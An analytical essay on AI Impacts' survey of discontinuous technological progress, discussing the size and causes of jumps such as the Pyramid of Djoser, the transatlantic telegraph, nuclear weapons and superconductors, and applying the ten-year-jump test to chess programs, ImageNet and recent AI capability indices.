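Grace made these judgements by eye. The researchers also noted relevant facts, such as whether the metric had at least five earlier records and whether anyone had recorded progress in the previous twenty years. If a jump did not look impressive, they usually gave a reason, often that the earlier records were few, old or erratic, or that another jump had just happened and left the current trend unclear.

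None of these facts was decisive on its own. The Pyramid of Djoser passed with only three earlier records, the last 1,350 years older. The Eiffel Tower's jump in the same trend was even longer but did not pass, because the height record had hardly moved for thousands of years. The same objection applies to the pyramid, so the judgements were not entirely consistent. However, the pyramid beat the previous record by a larger factor, nearly five compared with less than two for the tower.

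Each event on the list combines a judgement that there was a clear break from the trend with a best estimate that the jump exceeded a century. A new record can be far outside every plausible continuation of a trend even if nobody can tell whether it came 50 years early or 150. For several of the ten, the estimate is much less certain than the judgement.

### The Pyramid of Djoser

The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall. The previous record was the Anu Ziggurat, a temple platform in the Sumerian city of Uruk. *Historic trends in structure heights*, by AI Impacts, dates the ziggurat to about 4000 BC and gives its height as 13 metres. On an exponential trend, the pyramid was a jump of 8,510 years, which AI Impacts rounds to about 9,000.

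Three earlier heights spread over six thousand years are weak evidence for a trend. A World Economic Forum timeline (2019) has a similar gap of nearly 4,000 years between its first structure, the Tower of Jericho, and the next significant one, the Anu Ziggurat. AI Impacts says its early records are presumably incomplete, but thinks the large early jumps are unlikely to depend much on exactly which records it has.

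The size of the jump depends most on the last height before the pyramid, and Grace had doubts about that height. The ziggurat was a flat platform with a temple on top, and the temple looked to her about as tall as the platform. If the whole structure was 26 metres tall, the exponential formula gives a jump of about 1,800 years. That is less than a quarter of the original estimate, but still far more than a century.

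Grace does not give a specific cause. She sees the pyramid as the start of a period of much faster growth, in which five successive pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years. The second of them, at Meidum, also measured as a jump of more than a thousand years, but she did not count it as robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after the first. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

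### The *Great Eastern*

The engineers Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell built the SS *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship of 1858, to carry passengers to the Far East. Its tonnage was 22,990 by the builder's old measurement, which estimates a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width. The Royal Navy's largest ship in 1855 had a tonnage of 3,853. Measured against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was a jump of 416 years, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019).

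The 416-year estimate uses the navy's ships because data on the world's largest ships are missing. In 1855 the world's largest ship, the passenger liner RMS *Persia*, had a tonnage of 3,996, only slightly above the navy's record. If the world record had been rising more slowly than the navy's, the real jump was larger than estimated.

Old-style tonnage is a doubtful measure for steamships, which were longer for their width than sailing ships and filled much of their space with boilers and machinery. AI Impacts therefore also used displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The *Great Eastern* displaced 32,160 tons, against 6,065 for the navy's largest ship in 1855. This gives a jump of 407 years, so the choice of measure makes little difference.

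The shape of the trend makes a much greater difference. The navy's ships grew by an increasing percentage each year, and a type of curve called a hyperbola fits them better than an exponential does. AI Impacts used this one:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. Under the formula, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls by the same amount every year. Based on the navy's records of 1637 and 1855, it would reach zero in about 1869, when the formula gives infinite tonnage. The formula therefore predicts every possible ship size by 1869, so a ship from 1858 can be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend. The *Great Eastern* is 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 years ahead by displacement, for which the curve reaches infinity slightly later.

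These figures would barely qualify the ship as a moderate jump, but they are small only because the curve allows nothing larger. There are also good reasons to distrust the curve. Its predicted date for infinite ships kept moving. The same formula gives a date of about 1774 when fitted to the records of 1637 and 1682, and about 1836 when fitted to those of 1637 and 1762. Ships after 1858 did not follow the curve either. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and none had a greater gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, until 1901. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the ship about 40 years ahead by length.

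The likely cause is a mixture of better technology and bad commercial judgement. Wooden ships were close to their maximum size. The navy's longest wooden frigates, from the same year, suffered from the strain of their own length, and iron hulls allowed much larger ships. But AI Impacts notes that the *Great Eastern* seems to have been a financial failure. There was never enough traffic to the Far East for it, and its first Atlantic voyage earned $120,000 when its owners had expected $700,000. With so little demand for a ship of this size, other builders had no reason to match it for decades.

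Brunel built an absurdly large ship within about a decade of the date when the hyperbola implied unlimited size. Grace wondered whether he knew of the trend, or whether the same forces that had been enlarging warships also led him to build too large a ship.

### The two transatlantic telegraph cables

Until 1858 a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship, and the record was about 14 knots, or roughly nine days from New York to London. The first telegraph cable carried a 140-character message at the equivalent of 455 knots, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts as a jump of more than 2,000 years.

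AI Impacts chose a message length of 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily", and the length matters because the cable was very slow. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took 16 hours, and President Buchanan's reply of 149 words took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. Grace calculated that, at the speed of the Queen's message, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the limit would be about 3,400 words. For a message as long as the Queen's, the improvement from nine days to 16 hours is a jump of more than 800 years on a linear trend and about 150 on an exponential one. So the jump is large for short letters as well as very short messages, but it disappears for long documents.

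The cable failed after six weeks and about 400 messages, because an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signals and destroyed the insulation. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the project, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. In 1865 a new cable snapped after more than a thousand miles had been laid. The *Great Eastern*, by then a cable ship, laid a lasting cable the following year. This cable carried a 140-character message at about 35,000 knots, 78 times as fast as the first. AI Impacts measures this as a further jump of about 1,330 years.

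The second jump exists largely because the first cable worked so badly. If the 1858 cable had worked as well as the 1866 one, there would have been a single, larger jump, and the survey's list would have nine events. Counting two events is reasonable because there were two cables and two improvements. But they are not independent examples of a technology leaping ahead, so treating them as independent could inflate an estimate of how often such leaps occur.

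The choice of metric also made a jump more likely. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely in transatlantic message speed than in message speed generally, because the narrower metric leaves out technologies that work only over short distances or on land. Telegraphs were already working on land, for example, but those lines could not affect a record for crossing the ocean.

### How a range threshold produced two jumps

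The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) also broke speed records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace explains both by the same mechanism. However fast a vehicle is, it cannot set a record for crossing the ocean until it has the range to do so. If a new technology has a short range but is gaining speed faster than the current record-holder, its speed can pass the record without affecting the trend. Once its range is long enough, years of improvement in speed enter the record all at once.

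The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. Even six years overstates its lead, because the aeroplane's figure is a momentary top speed and the liner's is an average over thousands of miles. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and their speed kept rising while their range grew enough for the crossing.

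In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots when the ocean liner record was 26 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate, and the flight caused an equal jump in the speed at which a weapon could cross the ocean.

This jump has better earlier records than most of the ten. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, so the records between 1841 and 1909 are numerous and probably fairly complete for passenger steamships. AI Impacts could not rule out that some other kind of vessel was faster. The shape of the trend is more uncertain. Korzekwa used it as his example of a trend that a forecaster at the time could reasonably have expected to be exponential.

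The ICBM's jump came from the same mechanism, plus a physical constraint. The previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, set in 1945 by a Lockheed Constellation airliner, which AI Impacts counts because it could have carried a weapon. The Soviet R-7 missile, first successfully tested in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the jump as around 500 years (524 in its underlying calculation).

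A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches before its engines stop. On a flat Earth with no air, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. To cross 1,600 miles of ocean, it needs a launch speed of about 9,800 knots, of which about 7,000 is horizontal. A missile therefore can't cross the ocean without breaking the record by a wide margin.

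AI Impacts was unsure how fast the first ICBMs were, so it used this constraint to check its result. On its linear trend, the jump would be less than a century only if the missile's horizontal speed were below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would travel less than 300 kilometres. At 5,000 knots, the low end of AI Impacts' estimates for early ICBMs, the jump would still be about 250 years.

Grace points out that the jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aeroplanes, they would have crossed the ocean later, when aeroplanes might already have been nearly as fast. A jump is inevitable only if the new technology is improving faster and covering the required distance takes a speed far above the current record. An observer in the 1950s who followed both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, even though nothing in the trend for Atlantic crossings indicated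 it.

The ICBM's jump of 524 years is measured against a trend covering only the eight years from 1937 to 1945. The researchers noted that the trend was unclear, but that the jump was very big compared with any plausible trend. This supports the judgement that the ICBM broke the trend, but gives little reason to trust such an exact figure.

### The Paris Gun

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with a gun whose shells rose to 42.3 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) measures this as a 227-year jump in the greatest height reached by man-made means.

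Grace's summary gives the previous record as "around 1 mile", which appears to be a mistake. The calculation that produced 227 years uses about 17,000 metres (10.5 miles), for the German naval gun "Max" of 1914. One mile cannot be right, because a hydrogen balloon had already reached 2,700 metres in 1783, and AI Impacts starts its reference period with that balloon.

The researchers could have missed other guns. They found only one military record before the Paris Gun, but balloons held the overall record until around 1900, so missing shells matter mainly for the last few years before the gun. AI Impacts argues that a gradual climb would still have been surprising. If the height had risen in equal steps over the four years from 1914 to 1918, each year would have contained more than fifty years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts thinks unnoticed steady progress between 1893 and 1918 could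 have been enough to bring the jump below ten years, but considers this fairly unlikely.

Some uncertainty remains about the gun itself, because the Germans apparently dismantled the guns and never handed one to the Allies, although the Treaty of Versailles required it. But observers knew roughly where the gun stood and where its shells landed, and a shell's height is closely related to its range.

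Grace suggests that a gun able to shoot this high may have been possible for some time without being worth building. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians, which required range more than accuracy or destructive power. If this is right, the jump came mainly from a change in what an army wanted. Demand also helps explain the George Washington Bridge's jump of 132 years in 1931.

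### Nuclear weapons

The best explosive in 1942 was 1.85 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The figure given for the first nuclear weapons, 4,500 times, is for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which was the third to explode. The jump equals about 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate on an exponential trend and 3.8 million years on a linear one, so it is far more than a century on any reasonable trend.

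The most direct explanation is that nuclear weapons release the energy that holds an atom's nucleus together, which is far greater than the chemical energy released by earlier explosives. Physicists had only recently discovered fission. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, which limits how small a first weapon can be.

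That threshold is separate from the historical jump in the explosives trend, though people sometimes confuse the two. A nuclear pile changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fissile material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, noted that comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI concern this change inside a single pile. A pile can cross its threshold in moments whether or not the first bomb is thousands of times better than earlier explosives.

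Explaining the historical jump also requires explaining why nobody built a weaker nuclear weapon earlier. The United States began trying to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. This doesn't fit a possibility considered in AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, that a country might save up for a project that is useless until it has spent an enormous sum. AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth their cost when people discovered how to make them. If physicists had understood fission decades earlier, when the project was still too expensive, people might have seen the bomb coming for a long time.

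There is little doubt about the size of this jump, but it did not clearly extend to energy per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that a nuclear weapon cost about as much to manufacture during the war as conventional explosives with the same energy. Even with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the few bombs made during the war, it estimates that nuclear bombing was about as cost-effective as firebombing. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper. The cost advantage therefore grew over several years after 1945, unlike the immediate advantage in weight.

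### The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7

Mercury, the first known superconductor, was found in 1911 to lose all electrical resistance at about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record temperature for superconductivity was 23 kelvin. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 Bednorz and Müller found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that superconducted at up to 35 kelvin. The result surprised physicists, but it was only a 26-year jump in the record, and Grace did not count it as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. A year later a related material, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this second jump at 140 years.

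The likely cause is the discovery of a new family of materials, which researchers then explored very quickly. The record was around 125 kelvin by 1988. AI Impacts finds that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, so the jump also began a faster trend. The exact size of the jump is uncertain because sources disagree slightly on names and temperatures, and one graph that Grace saw has another material between the two on either side of the jump. She did not think this would change the conclusion that the record rose greatly around 1987.

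Grace wondered why the least surprising member of the family came first. She guessed that there were many unsurprising ones, and that people remember only those discovered before something more exciting.

### Linear and exponential sizes compared

AI Impacts used an exponential trend for the pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons, and a linear one for the other seven events. Applying both formulas to the same records and reference periods gives the following jump sizes in years. The *Great Eastern* figures use tonnage.

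| Event | Reference period | Linear | Exponential | AI Impacts' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 10,000–4000 BC | about 35,800 | 8,510 | exponential |
| *Great Eastern* | 1637–1855 | 1,787 | 416 | exponential |
| First telegraph cable | 1841–1856 | 2,083 | 204 | linear |
| Second telegraph cable | 1841–1858 | 1,329 | 12 | linear |
| Paris Gun | 1783–1914 | 227 | 61 | linear |
| First non-stop flight | 1841–1909 | 351 | 101 | linear |
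| George Washington Bridge | 1826–1929 | 132 | 54 | linear |
| Nuclear weapons | AD 800–1942 | 3.8 million | 6,802 | exponential |
| First ICBM | 1937–1945 | 524 | 28 | linear |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1911–1986 | 140 | 33 | linear |

All ten jumps exceed a century when measured against a linear trend, but only five do against an exponential one, and the flight exceeds it by only about a year. The other five shrink to between 12 and 61 years, which still makes each a jump of at least ten years. This comparison shows how much the list depends on the assumed shape of the trend. It should not replace the survey's figures, because an exponential curve fits some of these trends poorly.

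Under AI Impacts' rules, researchers treated a trend as linear unless it curved upward, as exponential growth does. The records before most of the five jumps did not curve upward. The superconducting record rose by about 0.6 kelvin a year in the 1930s but only 0.2 a year between 1941 and 1973. The altitude record rose by roughly 230 metres a year from 1783 to 1803, then by less than 90 a year up to 1914. Bridge spans grew more slowly after 1883 than before. The speed record for aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic rose by 36 knots between 1937 and 1938, then by 113 knots over the next seven years, or about 16 a year.

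The evidence for a linear trend is weak in some of these cases, particularly for the ICBM. The researchers gave an exponential trend a weight of 20 percent for the ICBM, 35 percent for the second cable and the superconductor, and 48 percent for the Paris Gun. The two trends give jumps of 227 years and 61 years for the Paris Gun, and the researchers weighted them almost equally.

The exponential figure of 12 years for the second cable is misleading because the reference period includes the first cable's enormous jump. The period runs from steamships in 1841 to the short-lived first cable in 1858. An exponential curve through those two records grows by about 24 percent a year, or ninefold a decade, although steamships had been improving by less than 2 percent a year. At the steamships' percentage rate, the second cable would be about 250 years ahead. The first cable also reduces the linear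 figure of 1,329 years, which would be much larger at the steamships' linear rate.

Averaging the two readings using the researchers' weights is a milder test than assuming every trend was exponential. With an ordinary weighted average, all ten events stay above a century, although the superconductor, at 103 years, is about as close to the cutoff as the bridge. With a weighted geometric average, which gives very large figures less influence, the superconductor falls to 85 years, and only it and the bridge drop off the list. These two are therefore the most likely to leave the list under a small change of method. Nuclear weapons, the pyramid and the first cable are the least likely to, since they exceed two centuries on either kind of trend.

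Grace thought the list might gain or lose three entries if closer attention corrected errors in the data and other details, so losing two events would be within her estimate. Treating every trend as exponential would remove five, even if every record in the survey were accurate.

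## Smaller jumps, doubtful jumps and smooth trends

Of the other 53 events in the survey, five caused a robust jump of between 10 and 100 years. The remaining 48 caused only jumps that Grace did not consider robust, although 18 of those events had a measured jump of more than 100 years.

### Five moderate jumps

The table lists the five moderate robust events and the records they broke. HMS *Warrior*, a British warship, appears twice because it caused a jump in each of two trends.

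| Event | Metric | Earlier record | New record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Warrior*, 1860 | Royal Navy ship tonnage | 4,236 | 6,039 | 77 years |
| HMS *Warrior*, 1860 | Royal Navy ship displacement | 7,000 tons | 9,180 tons | 59 years |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | tallest freestanding structure then standing | 169 m | 300 m | 54 years |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | official airspeed | 822 mph | 1,132 mph | 19 years |
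| Pellets fired into space, 1957 | altitude after one day | 1,340 km | 864,000 km | 35 years |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | tallest building ever | 509 m | 828 m | 90 years |

The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made the smallest jump but has the best earlier data. The 60 earlier records, going back to 1903, had risen by an average of 16 miles per hour a year. The jet's record was 19 years ahead of that trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, no other record up to 1976 was even ten years ahead. After the jet's record, the pace rose to 129 miles per hour a year until 1965. The RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* explains that Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s and that the government wanted a research aircraft to help it catch up.

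In October 1957 the scientist Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to fire the pellets, each about a centimetre across, away from Earth, and at least one apparently went into orbit around the Sun. They carried no instruments, so AI Impacts estimated their distance from their speed and direction. It measured the distance after one day, which was somewhat arbitrary, but counting the whole of their eventual distance at once would raise the jump only to 66 years. The size of the jump depends far more on the shape of the trend. The altitude record had grown almost sixteenfold in the previous 15 years, and the researchers treated that growth as exponential. On a linear trend the pellets would be about 10,000 years ahead. Grace adds that they would have been less surprising to someone who had followed rockets alone, because rockets were improving faster than the overall record.

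The Burj Khalifa in Dubai was 90 years ahead of the height trend for buildings, defined as structures with floors where people live or work. It was only 32 to 35 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures, because a 553-metre tower had held that record since 1975. Grace counted only the jump among buildings as robust, since the record for freestanding structures had not changed for 34 years.

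*Warrior* is the least certain of the five. Its jumps would be about 148 and 108 years on a linear trend, but would disappear on the hyperbola that best fits the navy's ships. Grace lists the ship among the robust events, but later in the same post calls it "non-robustly discontinuous".

### Large jumps from slow or uncertain trends

The Eiffel Tower was about 9,400 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then standing. It beat the 169-metre Washington Monument in both, so the difference comes entirely from the earlier rate of progress. For the first trend, the researchers used the average growth since 10,000 BC, about 1.4 centimetres a year, and for the second they used the growth since 1874, which was 2.2 metres a year.

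The two trends differ because the record height for standing structures can decrease. Lincoln Cathedral set an all-time record of 160 metres in 1311, which lasted until 1884. But medieval spires were damaged and not replaced, so shorter churches could take the record for standing structures, and builders broke it several times in the 1870s and 1880s. AI Impacts includes those later churches in only one of the trends. The smaller figure is easier to defend as a measure of what people in 1889 might have expected, but it depends on a trend of only four points. The larger figure depends heavily on the formula chosen for the trend, and an exponential would reduce it to about 1,900 years.

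When a trend is this slow, a tiny improvement can count as a large jump. Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest standing structure in 1569 by about two metres, a jump of 138 years. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was a jump of 1,465 years in each of the three trends for crossing the Atlantic. His ships averaged 5.8 knots, up from 3.3 on his first voyage. The researchers did not count this jump as robust because the only earlier crossing in their data was from about AD 1000, and nobody had been trying to cross quickly.

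Two early balloon flights are harder to judge. One reached 4,000 metres in 1784, a jump of 1,032 years, and another reached 7,280 metres in 1803, a jump of 1,693 years. The earlier rate of progress is little more than a guess, based on a height of 200 metres in 200 BC and a balloon that reached 2,700 metres in December 1783. AI Impacts thinks ancient kites might have flown one or two thousand metres high, and that an explosion at a gunpowder store in 1280 threw debris to about 2,500 metres.

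These doubts don't necessarily make the jumps smaller. If kites had already reached 2,000 metres in 200 BC, progress before 1783 was even slower than the researchers assumed, and the jump of 1784 was larger. They calculated that this jump would still be large if the true earlier rate were ten times higher. Even if the record rose steadily during the gap of almost twenty years before the 1803 balloon, each year would contain about 85 years of progress at the old rate. Grace rejected both jumps because the earlier records were sparse and the trend unclear. This seems strict, given that she accepted the Pyramid of Djoser with only three uncertain earlier records.

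Scientists on the Manhattan Project needed very bright light for high-speed photography, so they developed the argon flash, which is made by setting off explosives surrounded by argon gas. The first flash, in 1943, was about 45 times as intense as the best arc lamp of 1936. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* measures this jump as about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, based on a trend that begins in 424 BC with lenses for focusing sunlight.

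That average combines many centuries of slow progress with a faster period after 1808, when chemists first isolated magnesium, which burns very brightly. If the average started in 1808, the flash would be roughly 130 years ahead. This is still a large jump, but with so few records, another missing lamp could change the figure considerably.

The clearer change was in the pace of progress. Grace reports that light intensity grew by about 90 percent a year over the following 65 years, while AI Impacts gives 190 percent. The higher figure must be an error, because growth at that rate would multiply the intensity by about 10³⁰ in 65 years, and the best lasers are only about 10¹⁶ times as intense as an argon flash.

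Book production illustrates a problem with widely spaced data. The researchers counted the books Western Europe had produced in the previous hundred years, at intervals of a century until 1500. The figure for 1500, the first after the invention of the printing press, was a jump of 180 years. But the figures for 900 and 1200, before the printing press, were also jumps, of 162 and 135 years. Grace points out that a noisy trend with one record per century will sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess. Book prices also fell sharply after printing began, but they had apparently fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

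### Trends with no clear jump

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. These include the seven trends with too little data to search properly, so the absence of a jump is more informative for the other 11.

Three of the smooth trends were in particle accelerators. AI Impacts tracked particle energy, the energy available when particles collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. None of these ever jumped ten years ahead. Grace found that the eight trends related to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps, although nuclear weapons and superconductors both had them.

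Telecommunications improved smoothly even when the technology changed completely. The researchers found no jump in optical fibre alone or in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables, and they thought it unlikely that radio had caused a jump in message speed.

The researchers studied syphilis because they expected penicillin to have caused a jump somewhere, and treating syphilis was one of its main uses. They found no jump in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, or in American cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. A tentative look at the medical literature suggested that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it.

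Penicillin's main advantage over the previous syphilis drug seems to have been that treatment was much less unpleasant, so more patients would accept it. A better metric might therefore be the total burden of treatment, including the suffering it caused. No good figures exist for this, but Grace doubts that they would show a clear jump, because treatment was already improving quickly. Doctors were still using mercury shortly before the previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", appeared. After that, but before penicillin, they began treating some patients by deliberately infecting them with malaria.

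Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced a small and doubtful jump in output. The highest credible claim rose from 125 pounds per worker per day in 1788 to 333 in 1795, equal to 23 years of progress on an exponential trend. Even if missing records explain the much larger jumps measured for Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 and a gin from 1747, output was already rising fast when Whitney's gin appeared.

Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, are another case where the expected jump did not occur because of earlier progress. They fired quickly, but other guns of the time seem to have fired about as fast.

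### Why famous inventions can leave no jump

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) drew several generalisations from the technologies he had studied for the survey. One is that the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first equipment for purifying penicillin could not make enough of it to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot of light was too dim to photograph for publication.

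He gives the plausible reason that designers can more easily make something work at all if they neglect everything else. To get a First World War bomber across the ocean, designers had to increase its range, which was easier if it no longer had to carry bombs. A team that insists on a practical aircraft has a harder problem and will probably lose the race to a team that does not.

A poor first version often improves quickly because many easy improvements remain. Korzekwa reports that the product of bandwidth and distance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. A technology that improves this quickly can transform its field within a couple of decades without ever being ten years ahead of the previous record, especially if each improved version is soon included in the trend used to judge the next.

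Korzekwa also noticed that less famous advances often come just before a famous one. He was often surprised to find that this earlier progress greatly reduced or eliminated a suspected jump. For example, penicillin followed the "magic bullet", and the laser followed the argon flash.

Whether the laser counts as a jump also depends on the survey's rules. After the arc lamp and the argon flash had both far exceeded the old trend, the researchers adopted a new one based on just two records, which showed a 45-fold gain between 1936 and 1943. At that pace, light would have been more than 10,000 times as intense as the argon flash by 1960, when the first laser appeared. To be ten years ahead of the new trend, the laser would have needed to be about 2.5 million times as intense as the argon flash, so it is unsurprising that it did not count as a jump.

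Poor first versions cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Korzekwa's examples are on the list of ten large jumps. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was slow and soon failed, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. Both caused jumps because they were far ahead on speed, and the metric was speed, which doesn't measure their faults in reliability, comfort and capacity. A broader metric, such as the value of all messages sent across the ocean, would probably have changed much less at first. So whether a poor first version causes a jump depends heavily on whether the metric includes its weaknesses.

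The main exception to Korzekwa's first pattern is the nuclear bomb, which was usable from the start. Its designers had to solve many practical problems before their first test because they needed a weapon quickly and had very little fissile material. Korzekwa thinks that without these constraints they would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

Korzekwa did not test these patterns statistically, and he thought there was a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one was mostly wrong. Most of his examples were originally suggested as jumps, so they are not a fair sample of inventions. Grace's data somewhat support the idea that major advances change the pace of progress. She counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. But the method makes some of this overlap likely, because the researchers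 compare the first records at a new pace with the old pace.

### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI. The first is the year-end rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, as listed by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player's score depends on results against other rated players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the ratings rose very steadily in a straight line. The largest departure was in 2008, when the best program was four years ahead of the trend.

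Part of that gain came from hardware, because the association began using computers with more memory and faster processors in the same year that a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large gain around then, so better software caused some of it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not affect this trend, because the association tests programs on standard computers. The steady trend is therefore weak evidence of what a company could achieve with special hardware and a large budget.

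The second AI trend is much weaker evidence. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The contest started in 2010, so there were only two earlier results, the minimum for the survey's method. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 28.2 percent for the best program in 2010. The best in 2011 had about 25.8 percent, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 16.4 percent for AlexNet.

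This puts AlexNet three years ahead on the raw error rate. The researchers preferred two other scales, because reducing a 2 percent error rate to 1 is harder than reducing 50 percent to 49. AlexNet is four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead on its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). Elsewhere, AI Impacts gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 percent, which would raise the six-year figure to about seven.

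All these results depend on the improvement between two contests, in 2010 and 2011. If the error rate had fallen by 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.4, AlexNet would have been almost eight years ahead on the raw scale. A ten-year jump was impossible on that scale, because a program that labelled every image correctly in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead.

### The ten-year threshold in a fast field

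One reader of Grace's results objected that counting in calendar years excludes most recent technologies, because a ten-year jump is much harder to achieve when the trend is fast. The objection is arithmetically correct. Before 1569, the record for standing structures had grown by about 1.3 centimetres a year, so a ten-year jump required only 13 centimetres beyond the trend. In airspeed before 1956, it required about 160 miles per hour. Light intensity grew by 90 percent a year after 1943, so a ten-year jump would require a 600-fold gain beyond the trend.

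For example, AI Impacts (2022) added a trend for the greatest altitude reached by a person and found that Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 was a jump of 23 years. Apollo 8 took people around the Moon in 1968, more than a thousand times as high as Gagarin had gone, but this was a jump of only five years because the record had been rising so fast since 1961.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174. Epoch AI had estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the five-point gain equals about 0.36 years of progress, or a little over four months, before subtracting the time since the previous record.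 A ten-year jump would need about 140 points beyond the trend.

Starting from an earlier record makes little difference. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points. The index gained 13 points between then and November, which would have taken about 11 months at the earlier rate. It took nearly five, so the index was about six months ahead of its trend.

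Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154, so the index rose by 20 points between that model and Fable 5.2 a year later. A ten-year jump would require a single new model to beat the record by seven times as much.

The reference period matters here too, though not enough to change the result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. If the earlier pace was a little over 7 points a year, Fable 5.2's five points would equal about eight months of progress at that pace, and a ten-year jump would still need more than 70 points. Epoch AI also reports a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 on METR's Time Horizon benchmark. These are changes of pace, which can matter a great deal even if no single model is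 far ahead of the trend.

A combined index may hide larger jumps on individual tests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of that mathematics test in early 2026. Fable 5 later scored 88 percent. But a score cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how many years ahead of its trend it can jump. Once it is rising by more than 10 percentage points a year, even a perfect score cannot be ten years ahead of a linear trend.

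Almost nothing could pass the test for a ten-year jump, so the lack of such jumps in AI is weak evidence that AI progress is gradual in the sense that matters to the objector. But calendar years still suit one of the survey's purposes, which was to learn how much warning people might get. If a model arrives six months early, people lose six months to prepare, however many points it gains. The survey lacks a category for leads of months or a few years, which could be important in a field where companies release new models several times a year.

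A threshold based on how far records usually stray from each trend would also treat fast and slow fields more evenly. The chess programs of 2008 might pass it, since the ratings were otherwise so regular. Fable 5.2's five-point gain is less convincing, because a single score can be uncertain by more than that. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro spans almost seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

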